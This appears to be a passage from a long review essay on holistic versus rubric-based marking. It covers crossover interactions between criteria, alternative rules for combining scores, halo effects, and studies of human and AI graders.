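Alastair Pollitt, who worked for the Cambridge examination board, reached a similar position from measurement theory. In *Let's stop marking exams* (Pollitt, 2004), he argues that examiners are asked for many tiny judgements, when the public needs one large judgement of a performance's overall quality. Tiny judgements are easier to mark consistently, so exam boards come to value reliability over validity, and question writers drop good questions that are hard to mark. He also sees no reason why a weighted sum of small judgements should equal the right large one. Following the psychologist Donald Laming, Pollitt holds that all judgement is comparison, so a marker who grades a single script is comparing it with others that she remembers or imagines, and each marker imagines different ones. He proposes to remove this problem through comparative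 judgement, in which judges compare two real scripts side by side. If a judge of severity $s$ sees two scripts as worth $\theta_A-s$ and $\theta_B-s$, the difference is $\theta_A-\theta_B$, whatever $s$ is.

Only differences in severity cancel out, though. A judge who values insight more and one who values completeness more will still choose differently between A and B, and pooling their choices gives a compromise between two ideas of quality. Comparative judgement can still produce a very stable ranking. In Whitehouse and Pollitt's *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays, and the ranking had a reliability of 0.97. It is unclear how much of this reliability comes from judging whole essays and how much from combining many people's decisions, a question Benton and Gallacher raise in their title,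 *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* Bramley and Wheadon, in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, describe the result as a scale of "perceived quality", which accurately names what the judges agree on.

### How lecturers mark

Sadler's first anomaly is a claim about how people mark, so researchers can check it by watching them. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked twelve lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while each graded two of their own students' essays or similar assignments. Six taught teacher education, and the others taught history, English literature, business and performing arts.

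Almost all the lecturers reached the mark through an overall judgement, and none marked separate elements and combined them. They noticed features as they read, placed the work in a broad band such as upper second class, and then either settled quickly on a mark or went back to check and refine it. Seven mentioned criteria aloud, but mostly after choosing the band, to help fix the exact mark or to justify it. Four had no written criteria to hand, and two more had them but didn't use them in deciding the grade. Five of the six who did use them were teacher educators, who may have picked up the habit from schools or inspectors. Lecturers who turned to the criteria while still reading tended to check whether something was present without judging how good it was.

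Two-thirds of the lecturers also compared the assignment with other students' work, as Pollitt would predict. One decided, after reading a weaker second assignment, that he had marked the first too low, and changed the marks to widen the gap. But asking each lecturer to mark two assignments may have encouraged such comparisons.

A small think-aloud study can show that a way of working exists and in what order its steps occur, but it is much weaker evidence of how common that way of working is. Suppose 22% of all lecturers add up separate marks. A random sample of twelve would still include none of them about one time in twenty, since $0.78^{12}\approx 0.05$. These twelve were volunteers, mostly from teaching and the humanities, so the study could more easily have missed such lecturers. Thinking aloud may also change how people think. Bloxham and colleagues cite an experiment in which people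 who talked while comparing stories noticed surface features more and deep similarities less, although studies of school examiners found no significant effect on grades.

The order of the steps also doesn't show whether a formula could reproduce the grades. As far as anyone knows, Dawes's judges weren't adding up weighted scores in their heads either, but a weighted sum fitted to their decisions predicted outcomes better than they did. A lecturer could experience her judgement as a single impression and give the same marks as a simple sum would.

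Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016), in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, looked for the unstated criteria that markers use. They used a form of the psychologist George Kelly's repertory grid. Typically, a person looks at items in threes and says how two of them resemble each other and differ from the third. These distinctions then become scales on which the person rates every item. The 24 experienced assessors, from four disciplines, differed in which characteristics they noticed, how they ranked them and how they scored work on them. The researchers examined the history assessors' individual ratings more closely and found several sources of inconsistent marking. They concluded that some variation is inevitable because marking decisions are so complex and intuitive.

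This result supports holists' claim that experts use more than the official criteria, but it counts against both of their stronger claims. Historians used the grid to put their implicit criteria into words, so those criteria could be stated. Their criteria also differed, so a grade for the whole essay depends on which historian gives it.

### When one attribute reverses the value of another

The holists' most precise argument is Sadler's point that a typical rubric ignores interactions, where the value of one attribute depends on another. This argument doesn't depend on how people mark. Six criteria have 15 possible two-way interactions and 42 of higher order. Most interactions do little harm to the accuracy of a summed score, as Dawes's ellipses showed. The harmful kind is a crossover, where an attribute that improves one answer makes another worse.

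Confidence is an example. A reader who can't check an answer is better off if a correct one is confident, so that she acts on it, and if a wrong one is hesitant, so that she doesn't. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $t$ be 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hesitant one, and let the score be $f(c)+g(t)$, where $f$ and $g$ can be any functions at all. Then the two preferences require

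$$\begin{aligned}
f(1)+g(1)>f(1)+g(0)\;&\Rightarrow\; g(1)>g(0),\\
f(0)+g(0)>f(0)+g(1)\;&\Rightarrow\; g(0)>g(1).
\end{aligned}$$

They can't both be true. Rescaling the total doesn't fix the mistake if the totals stay in the same order. This is the simplest kind of failure of preferential independence. Multiplying positive scores instead of adding them fails too, because higher confidence would still raise every answer's score.

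A crossover may cause few ranking errors. The true order, from best to worst, is correct and confident, correct and hesitant, wrong and hesitant, and wrong and confident. The sum $2c+t$ orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses only the two wrong answers. If all the answers are correct, it makes no mistakes. A crossover matters when the answers differ on the attribute that reverses the other's effect. A and B do, because only one of them gives sound advice on termination.

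Holists often say, more loosely, that good work is more than the sum of its parts. The philosopher G. E. Moore made this a general principle in 1903, using the term "organic unity" for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) gives the example of mediocre footballers who play well together and beat a team of brilliant individuals. But a rubric only has to rank answers correctly, and it can still do so for many organic unities, such as the earlier case of accuracy multiplied by clarity. The confidence example is a stronger objection than Moore's principle because it prevents a rubric from even ranking the answers correctly.

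Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised a related assumption in moral philosophy, that each factor contributes the same amount in every case. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. James Rachels, for example, imagined one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and lets him die. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan objected that this inference relies on the assumption, because if factors interact, a difference that doesn't matter between these two men may matter elsewhere.

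The same mistake is easy to make when testing a rubric. If its author adds a damages estimate to a sound answer and practitioners prefer the result, she has learned how much the estimate improves sound answers, but not whether it helps answers that wrongly recommend termination.

Defenders of sums can respond by redefining the attributes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a parallel moral example, in which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. He replies that what matters is whether people get what they deserve, and that the values can add up again once desert is what we value. He treats additivity as a constraint on how to describe values, so an apparent failure is a reason to revise the description. For confidence, the new attribute would be whether the answer's confidence fits its correctness. Let $m$ be 1 if it does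 and 0 if it doesn't. The sum $2c+m$ then gives the four answers scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which puts them in the right order.

The repair works, but a grader now has to decide on the first attribute before rating the second, and so does some of the combining that was left to the formula. In the extreme case, a rubric could have a single attribute called "quality", and its total would be right whenever the grader was. The crossover therefore shows that no sum of *these* attributes works, and that attributes whose sum does work may not be separate enough to rate independently.

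### How much the holistic case proves

Sadler's evidence supports some versions of the claim about lists much better than others. The most modest version is that a given rubric omits something important, which anyone can confirm by finding one good answer that the rubric undervalues. A bolder version is that nobody could write a complete list before seeing the answers. Emergent criteria support this, since able people often respond to open tasks in ways that the examiner didn't foresee. The boldest version is that some criteria can't be listed even after seeing the answers. Emergent criteria are poor evidence for this, because Sadler describes the marker as knowing what the missing criterion is. For example, a marker who has read answer B can state the point about late deliveries in one sentence.

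Sadler proposes testing whether a list of criteria covers enough by trying to find or create two kinds of counterexample: work that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, and work that is strong on every criterion but not good. The list passes if neither can be found or created. The second kind is the fairer test of a weighted sum, because a weighted sum can be high without excellence on every criterion. But failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, and even if one is found, a longer list might still pass.

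Judges' own explanations give some evidence that shared criteria account for much of how they assess quality. *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays* (Whitehouse, 2012) examined notes by people who had made comparative judgements. They mostly used the language of the mark scheme and the official assessment objectives to describe the knowledge in the essays. They used it less to describe skills, although those comments could still be linked to it indirectly. So these judges did not show a wholly different idea of quality when freed from the mark scheme. But they already knew the official criteria from their training and teaching, and their notes could not record anything they were unable to put into words.

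Even if experts respond to something no list contains, they may also respond to irrelevant things. Sadler lists faults that researchers have documented in holistic marking since the 1920s. Markers get tired, become stricter or more lenient as they go, favour students they like, and mark a mediocre essay down because the previous ones were excellent. Bloxham, writing in Times Higher Education, cites a small 2006 survey in which tutors gave significantly higher marks to essays in 12-point type than in 10-point type. In *‘You can see the quality in front of your eyes’*, Bloxham also cites studies in which first impressions and presentation influenced markers. Length can also influence experts when they choose between answers.

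Sadler replies that scoring a criterion also takes judgement, so it is open to the same biases, and he sees little reason to expect errors on different criteria to cancel out. He is right about errors with a common cause, such as liking the student. Unrelated errors do partly cancel in a total, which gives separate scores some advantage. Still, criteria on their own don't make markers reliable. SEDA's *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024) recounts how a president of the British Psychological Society tested marking on his own degree programme, where staff had carefully specified the assignments and criteria. The marks remained unreliable, and adding second and external markers made the problem worse because they had different standards.

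Holistic grades are also hard to appeal, even when they come with reasons. If the marker judged the whole answer first and found reasons afterwards, disputing those reasons doesn't challenge the judgement behind the grade. Bloxham argues that universities can't simply tell students to trust assessors' deep knowledge of their subject. Sadler answers that rubrics have a similar problem, since careful-looking steps make a grade seem better founded than it is and discourage students from questioning it. This objection is good when markers chose the grade first and filled in the criterion scores to fit, but weaker when they scored the criteria first, because the student can then see and dispute what produced the grade.

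In a 2020 review of arguments against rubrics, Sadler's critics Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jonsson also objected that many rested on personal experience or anecdote. That objection applies to Sadler's six anomalies, which he reported without counts, although the think-aloud study has since given the first some support. It doesn't affect the argument from crossovers, which is a matter of logic and needs only one genuine case.

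Holists have replied mostly by explaining how to make whole-answer judgement trustworthy. In later work, Sadler proposed that assessors "calibrate" themselves by judging sample work, comparing their verdicts with those of other experts and discussing the differences. After that, he thinks, one assessor's judgement deserves trust without a second marker. *Applying Sadler's principles in holistic assessment design* (2023) describes an attempt to apply his ideas in an English course for 65 international science students at a Canadian university. The instructor had first tried to write a rubric, but couldn't find one that rewarded sophisticated interpretations without penalising acceptable descriptions too heavily. She replaced it with a recorded conversation of five to seven minutes, in which each student explained how the language of a science textbook worked, and she judged the performance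 as a whole. The account shows that a teacher can run such an assessment, but it comes from the people who designed it and doesn't test whether another assessor would have given the same grades. Calibration could improve agreement between assessors, but assessors who calibrate together can also come to share a bias.

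## The case for keeping criteria but changing the list or the sum

Some people take a position between holists and supporters of adding up scores. They think experts can break quality down into criteria, but object to how rubrics usually do it. The usual rubric has a list that is fixed once grading starts and a total in which a point gained on one criterion can offset a point lost on any other. In the contract case, either feature can cause the worse answer to rank higher.

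### Other ways of combining the scores

Suppose a grader rates two new answers from 0 to 1 on correctness, reasoning and depth. Answer D is deep but mostly wrong, with ratings of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Answer S is solid on all three, with ratings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Which answer scores higher overall depends on the rule for combining the ratings.

| Combining rule | D | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
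| Mean | 0.67 | 0.63 | D |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.63 | S |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | S |
| Mean, but at most 0.5 if correctness is below 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | S |

The geometric mean multiplies the three ratings and takes the cube root, so one low rating pulls the result down sharply. The minimum uses only the lowest rating. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for grading AI agents, offers both as alternatives to a weighted mean, but it uses them to combine scores across the steps of an agent's work, not across attributes.

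The first three rules belong to one family, the power means:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The result is the mean when $p=1$, and it approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. The lower $p$ is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. The ranking of D and S reverses when $p$ is just under 0.7. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses $p=-8$ at one step of a method for choosing criteria. With that value, D would get 0.23 and S would get 0.62.

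None of this rules out adding ratings in general. The geometric mean ranks answers as the sum of their log ratings does (−1.82 for D and −1.38 for S), and the other power means rank them by a sum of powers. Even the plain mean ranks S higher if correctness gets more than 37.5% of the weight instead of a third. The choice among these rules depends on how much a high rating on one criterion should compensate for a low rating on another.

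A gate is a condition that an answer must pass before its other points count in full. A veto sets a failing answer's score to zero, and a cap limits it, as in the last row of the table. In the contract case, a cap of 0.5 on answers with unsound advice about termination would put B ahead of A, 0.7 to 0.5. A gate can guarantee that no answer without the decisive point beats one that has it. Weights alone can do this only if that point counts for more than all the others together. With nine other criteria worth 8 points each, it would need more than 72 points, but the PRBench scale stops at 10.

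Groups of criteria that must all hold are a problem for sums. Suppose a client needs both the filing deadline and the right court, because either is useless without the other. The rubric gives 2 points for the pair and 1 point for a cost estimate. Among answers that name the right court, one with the deadline should beat one with the cost estimate, 2 points to 1. Among answers that name the wrong court, the one with the cost estimate should win, 1 point to 0. If each criterion had its own weight, the deadline would have to be worth more than the estimate in the first comparison and less in the second, which no set of weights allows, as with the crossover between confidence and correctness.

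Another option is to let the grader do the combining. She reads the whole list and gives one overall score, making whatever exceptions she thinks fit, but nobody else can see what rule she used. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure what a rubric leaves open, by computing the difference between two answers under every set of weights the rubric allows. If the rubric requires only that each attribute get at least a fifth of the weight, the difference between D and S ranges from 0.14 in D's favour to 0.18 in S's favour. The rubric then doesn't determine which answer is better, and a grader who picks one is relying on a judgment that isn't in the rubric.

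AI graders often choose between answers with different strengths without stating the assumption behind their choice. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks such as arithmetic, showing each pair in both orders. In every pair, each answer was better on at least one criterion, and the instructions didn't settle the trade-off. The model named a winner in 176 of the 400 trials, and in 119 of those it didn't state its assumption.

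Six smaller models received only the criterion results and were told not to pick a winner when criteria conflicted and not to go by the majority. They still picked one in between 9% and 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. In all 577 cases where one of these models chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had won on more criteria, so an equally weighted sum would have made the same choice. With reasoning switched on, three models wrongly picked a winner only twice in 9,720 judgments, so not all AI graders have this fault.

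### Tests that changed only the rule

Qian and colleagues tested different ways of combining verdicts on criteria into an overall score, while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. They used HealthBench, where physicians wrote criteria for medical answers, and RubricBench, which has expert criteria for areas such as coding, science and safety. The baseline was a flat weighted sum. One alternative grouped the criteria into a hierarchy, another reweighted them, and a third did both.

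None of the alternatives to a flat sum of the criteria was consistently better at picking the preferred answer. With one AI model judging the criteria, the flat sum picked it 73.2% of the time, and the alternatives 72.2% to 72.6%. With another judge, the flat sum reached 73.0%, reweighting 73.3%, and both hierarchical versions 71.3%.

This result provides little evidence about gates, because Qian and colleagues didn't include any. Their hierarchy seems to average within branches and then across them, which would make it a weighted sum. For example, a criterion that counts for half of a branch worth a third of the total has a weight of one sixth. Dawes's flat maximum would predict their result.

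Changing the rule also makes no difference where the criteria agree. Pan and colleagues examined 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people judged two AI systems on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. In 78% of the comparisons, one system was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so it would win under any rule that gives every criterion some credit. Leaving out overall ties, the winner by an equally weighted sum differed from the rater's choice in 0.9% of these cases. This rose to 3.9% where three criteria favoured one system and one favoured the other, and to about 13% where the split was two to one with the fourth criterion tied. The rule therefore matters most in close calls, which are more likely between two expert-level answers than between a good answer and a bad one, because each expert-level answer will usually have some advantage.

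Those figures probably overstate how well the sum works, since the same person gave the criterion ratings and the overall verdict, and a halo effect would make them match. In MultiPref, another set of human ratings, four people judged each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. Pan and colleagues took 2,707 comparisons in which the criteria didn't conflict and predicted each person's overall choice. The same rule was wrong 0.6% of the time when it used that person's own criterion ratings, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average of the other three people's ratings. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the halo effect, but swapping the raters changed far more verdicts than any change of rule did in Qian and colleagues' test.

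Gates did better in a test reported in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026). An AI model turned each rubric into a kind of flowchart before it saw any answers. A flowchart might combine factuality and completeness, then cap the result if the answer was unsafe. The table shows how often each of three methods exactly matched the reference score on a scale from 1 to 5. The weighted sum and the flowchart used the same criterion judgments.

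| Dataset | One overall score | Weighted sum | Flowchart with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen | 41.0% | 41.9% | 44.5% |
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 43.0% | 44.3% | 50.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 35.8% | 40.5% | 43.8% |
| SummEval relevance | 24.1% | 33.0% | 33.3% |

The order of the answers hardly changed. On the second dataset, where the gain was largest, the correlation with the reference scores rose only from 0.664 to 0.678, and on the last two it fell slightly. The flowchart also rounded to whole scores differently, so gates may not explain all of the gain. More exact matches help an examiner decide who passes, but they are little help in choosing between two good answers. The single overall score matched least often on all four datasets, yet on SummEval it had the highest correlation of the three methods (0.454, against 0.401 for the weighted sum).

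*ExecRubrics* replaces written criteria with short computer programs. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, for instance, a program can reward other antibiotics and penalise recommending amoxicillin without a warning. But the experiments turned each criterion into a separate program and added the results with equal weights, so they didn't test conditions that link criteria. The best programs picked the preferred answer 53% of the time on HealthBench, 91% on ArgQuality (a set of arguments) and 75% on HelpSteer, compared with 52%, 76% and 62% for an AI judge scoring the ordinary criteria. Guessing would give 50% on HealthBench. Each figure for the programs is also the best of nine versions, some of which did worse than the ordinary criteria.

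Another option is to keep the sum and add an overall rating to it. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one AI model score answers criterion by criterion and, separately, as a whole. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a scoring method ranks better answers higher, the criteria alone scored 77.0, the overall rating alone 80.0, and their average 84.7. Weng and colleagues believe the overall rating captures something the criteria miss, and it may, but averaging two imperfect scores usually helps anyway. A fairer comparison would be with the average of two overall ratings. Holists could also cite the result as partial support for their view, since half of the final score is a judgement of the whole answer.

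### Weights on paper and in practice

Before replacing a sum, a rubric's author should check how much each criterion actually affects it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that AI judges can give equally weighted criteria unequal influence when they score on a continuous scale. If a judge gives 0.95 for meeting one criterion and 0.05 for failing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, the first has more than four times the effect of the second.

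Human markers' weights can also differ from what their department expects. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) analysed 3,436 exam essays from a British university department, each given an overall mark and rated on seven criteria. It predicted the marks from the ratings with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can pick up thresholds and interactions. The staff who designed the rubric had expected critical reflection and development of the argument to make up 50% of a second-year mark and 60% of a third-year one, but in the model they accounted for 32% and 31%. The range and relevance of the literature had the largest weight in both years, at 27%.

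These percentages measure how much each criterion helped the prediction. They aren't exact weights, especially as several criteria were highly correlated. The researchers didn't compare the forest with a plain weighted sum, so the study doesn't show that markers' judgements needed a more complicated rule. But it shows that holistic marks can reward something other than what the department says it values most. After discussing the findings with its markers, the department replaced holistic marking with a formula.

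### Taking criteria from answers and comments

That department had found its criteria by asking five experienced markers to bring poor, good and excellent coursework and explain what separated them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes an automated version for training AI models, in which new criteria come from comparing pairs of answers. In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other that the chalky product dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Comparing them leads to a new criterion against irrelevant detail. The quality of new criteria still depends on the quality of the comparison. In this case, a chemist might object to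 the supposedly better answer, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

Lists written from the question alone leave a lot out. Qian and colleagues found that an AI model's list covered 52% of the experts' criteria according to one AI judge and 42% according to another. Building the list as a tree, from broad headings down to details, raised coverage to 57% and 44%. Between 11% and 27% of the criteria in the tree were valid and relevant but missing from the experts' lists, so if the AI judges were right, the experts' lists were incomplete too.

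Qian and colleagues got mixed results from letting the model read the answers before it wrote the criteria. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points on three of their six test sets and fell by 1 to 5 points on the other three. They did better by testing candidate criteria on six sample answers of varying quality, separate from the answers to be graded. A criterion scored well if it separated the samples and two AI judges agreed on it. Used alone, this test selected invalid criteria 18% of the time, since a criterion can separate good answers from bad ones for an irrelevant reason, such as length. The researchers therefore checked first that each criterion was relevant to the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also refine their rubrics over several rounds in *Chasing the Tail*.

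The full method builds a tree of criteria and tests them on sample answers. It beat the same AI model's direct choice between the answers on all six test sets, by 1 to 10 points, whereas a list written from the question alone had lost to that direct choice on three of them. The full method still added up its criteria with fixed weights, so a better list produced the gains without a new way of combining the criteria. However, the judge in both cases was an AI model, whose direct choice may be much worse than a practising expert's.

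Experts also reveal their criteria in the comments they write on drafts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to infer a list of criteria from such comments, predict other comments from the list, and revise the list where the predictions failed. Each criterion includes examples and a description of when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria. The same model then rated from 0 to 10 how well the predictions for new texts matched the actual comments. Across nine tasks, the average rating was 2.90 without a list, 4.93 with one, and 3.97 with three similar past examples instead of a list.

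In seven of the nine tasks, however, an AI model had written the texts, and the researchers had built the comments from an existing rubric. The largest gain was on one of these tasks, about cybersecurity, where the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. This shows that the method can recover a list known to exist, but holists doubt that a complete list exists for experts' judgement. Scores rose much less on the two tasks with naturally written comments, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The low score for proposals may reflect tacit knowledge that no list captured, or it may arise because a passage can deserve several different comments and nobody can predict which one a reviewer will write.

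### Whether a growing list concedes the point

Holists can reply that people who keep adding criteria to their list concede the holist point. Somebody has to notice that an answer is better before anyone can write a criterion explaining why, so the expert's judgement of the whole answer comes before the list. Holists are largely right about where criteria come from. People who revise their lists no longer claim that an examiner can finish the list before reading any answers.

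Defenders of criteria still claim that graders can use them once a reader has identified them. After one reader of the contract answers notices the point about late deliveries, other graders can check every answer for it, including new ones. The holists' bolder claim would be true only if the list never settled, so that the thousandth answer required as many new criteria as the tenth and each new criterion was useful only once. Researchers could test this by freezing a list, grading new answers with it, and counting how often experts reject the result because of something missing from the list. Yoshida and colleagues took a step in this direction by using new texts, but they predicted comments rather than grades.

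Revising a list also creates problems. Whoever adds a criterion has to rescore the earlier answers or else judge the answers by different standards. Students who received the original list can fairly complain about the change, which is the broken promise Sadler describes. A grader who writes new criteria for each answer to support a verdict she has already reached is still grading holistically, and the criteria only add work.

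A longer list can also make the sum worse. The decisive point in the contract case counts for 10% of the total when there are ten equal criteria, but only about 3% when there are thirty. Anyone who adds criteria therefore has to adjust the weights each time, or use a gate for the few points that decide whether the advice is sound.

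## Essay scoring and whether traits are judged separately

Weights, caps and gates help only if the scores they combine measure different things. If a grader forms one opinion of an answer and records it under ten headings, no rule for combining the scores can recover the detail she left out. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with student essays, because testing programmes have thousands of essays and trained raters who score separate attributes, or traits, such as organization and grammar.

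### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the halo effect its name in 1920, when he wrote that raters spread "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole" over separate features. *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (Kim, 2020) reports that the researcher Wells had noticed the effect in 1907, when judgements of American authors' separate literary traits leaned towards their general merit. Kim gives three possible causes. A general impression may influence the rating of every trait, one striking trait may influence the ratings of the others, or the rater may be unable to tell the traits apart, perhaps because the rubric describes them vaguely.

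Halo distorts a total score less than it distorts the separate scores. Kim cites a 1989 meta-analysis that found only a weak relation between halo and accuracy, and a rater whose general impression is sound can rank essays well even if each trait score only repeats that impression. But a gate, which caps the total when one particular score is too low, works only if that score is right. In the contract case, a grader impressed by answer A's thoroughness may score its advice on termination as sound, and the cap would then not apply.

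Correlated trait scores don't prove a halo effect, because students who organize an essay well often spell well too. To measure the effect, researchers need to know how strongly the traits would correlate without it.

### Different raters for different traits

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, estimated halo effects using 2,000 essays that seventh-graders wrote on one question. The traits were development of ideas, organization, voice and conventions, each scored from 0 to 3. Of six groups of 40 raters, four scored one trait each, one scored all four traits, and one gave only a holistic score. For each essay, the researchers added the scores of two randomly chosen raters from each group.

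Correlations between traits ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 when different people scored each trait, and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same people scored all four. The increase was between 0.12 and 0.17 for every pair of traits. When raters scored all four traits, their voice scores correlated more strongly with their own organization scores (0.75) than with other people's voice scores (0.61).

The researchers didn't assign raters to groups at random, and the group that scored all four traits had the fewest raters under 60. But its raters agreed with one another about as often as the single-trait raters did, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain the gap.

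### The ceiling on correlations

Random error in two sets of scores limits how strongly they can correlate. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that isn't random error. If the errors in scores $x$ and $y$ are unrelated, then

$$r_{xy}=\rho_{xy}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}\;\le\;\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}},$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities and $\rho_{xy}$ is the correlation that the scores would have without error. Suppose a trait total has a reliability of 0.7 and an overall rating 0.8. They can't be expected to correlate above $\sqrt{0.56}$, about 0.75, even if they measure exactly the same thing. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.70 might conclude that the total misses half of the variation in quality, since $0.70^2$ is 0.49. But 0.70 is 94% of the ceiling, so most of the apparent gap is noise.

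The formula fails if the errors are related, as they may be when one person gives both scores, so a correlation above the ceiling is a sign of shared error. Lai and colleagues report the correlation between two raters in the same group for each trait. If that correlation is $r$, the sum of two raters' scores has a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$. The ceilings below are calculated from these reliabilities.

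| Traits | Different raters | Ceiling | Same raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Organization and voice | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Organization and conventions | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

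Every correlation stays below its ceiling when different raters score the traits, but four of the six exceed theirs when the same raters do, three of them by more than 0.1. Some of the shared error may come from severity rather than halo, because a strict rater who takes a point off every trait also makes the traits rise and fall together.

The table also shows that halo explains only part of the correlation between traits. Organization and voice correlate 0.63 even when different raters score them, which is nearly the maximum possible given the noise in the ratings. Apart from that noise, people who scored only organization and people who scored only voice put the essays in almost the same order. Development and conventions are much easier to tell apart.

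Lai and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations, on the holistic scores and the traits that different raters had scored. They concluded that raters could distinguish at most two factors, conventions and a general writing ability that covered everything else, and even these correlated at 0.85. The evidence for exactly two is not strong, since a model with four factors was better on one measure of fit, and models with one and two factors were indistinguishable on another.

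In a separate analysis of halo, they found that the single-trait raters' scores also shared a component beyond the four traits, which correlated 0.91 with the component shared by the all-trait raters' scores. They call this "somewhat odd", because no single-trait rater had scored a second trait. One possible explanation is that raters scoring a single trait still respond to the essay's overall quality, or to another visible feature, such as its length.

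### Changing the order of the traits

If each score influences the next, changing the order in which traits are scored should change the correlations between their scores. Kim tested this with 30 essays by Asian learners of English, chosen because earlier ratings had shown uneven strengths. Eleven newly trained raters scored content, organization, vocabulary and language use in that order, in reverse order and in random order, with at least a week between rounds. They saw one criterion at a time and couldn't go back to change a score.

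The average correlation between criteria was 0.76 when raters scored them in the standard order, 0.79 in reverse order and 0.74 in random order. Content and organization correlated 0.90 when raters always scored one right after the other, and 0.86 in random order. Carry-over from the previous score can therefore explain only a little of the overlap. Either the raters applied a general impression regardless of order, or they couldn't separate the criteria.

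Four experienced teachers had already scored the same essays on a different schedule. Each scored all the essays on one criterion, waited at least a week, and then scored them in a new order on the next. Their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.61, while the new raters' ranged from 0.60 to 0.90. This suggests that scoring every essay on one criterion before starting the next reduces halo, but the teachers were also more experienced, so it's unclear from Kim's data how much of the difference came from the schedule. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure* recommends the same procedure for admissions applications.

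### Essay length

Different raters can also agree because they respond to the same visible feature. In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008) studied 930 essays from a 30-minute test for learners of English. They compared the essays' holistic scores with new scores for development, organization, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and mechanics. For most essays, one group of raters scored development and organization, and another group scored the four language traits.

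Each trait correlated between 0.72 and 0.90 with the holistic score, and the traits correlated between 0.66 and 0.89 with one another. A halo effect within a single rater can't explain why development and vocabulary correlated above 0.8, because different raters scored them in most cases. Word count correlated about 0.90 with the holistic score, as highly as any trait.

Lee and colleagues removed the effect of length by calculating partial correlations. For two scores $x$ and $y$ and length $z$, the simplest version is

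$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

On one of the two essay questions, development correlated 0.88 with the holistic score and 0.88 with length, and the holistic score correlated 0.89 with length. Controlling for length with the partial correlation formula reduces the correlation between development and the holistic score to about 0.45. Lee and colleagues also allowed for a curved relationship with length, and got 0.35. After their adjustment, vocabulary, sentence variety and grammar remained more strongly correlated with the holistic score (0.44 to 0.55) than development, organization and mechanics did (0.24 to 0.40). The traits' correlations with one another fell to between 0.15 and 0.69.

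Controlling for length also removes some real quality, because fluent writers produce more in half an hour and developing an argument takes more than three sentences. These results therefore don't show that raters simply counted words. Controlling for length also leaves noisier scores. Development had a reliability of about 0.88, so about 12% of its variation was error. Length accounted for 77% of the variation, so error made up about half of the remaining 23%. If the holistic scores were about as reliable, even perfect underlying agreement would produce a partial correlation of only about 0.45.

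The design of the study also raised the original correlations. Raters had to give essays of less than about 90 words the lowest score on every trait. More than half of the sample was deliberately selected to cover the full range of holistic scores, and a wider range tends to raise correlations.

Even so, some essays had distinct strengths and weaknesses. About 13% of the essays on one question and 11% on the other had trait scores too uneven to fit a single level of ability, and mechanics was often the trait that differed.

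### Totals compared with overall ratings

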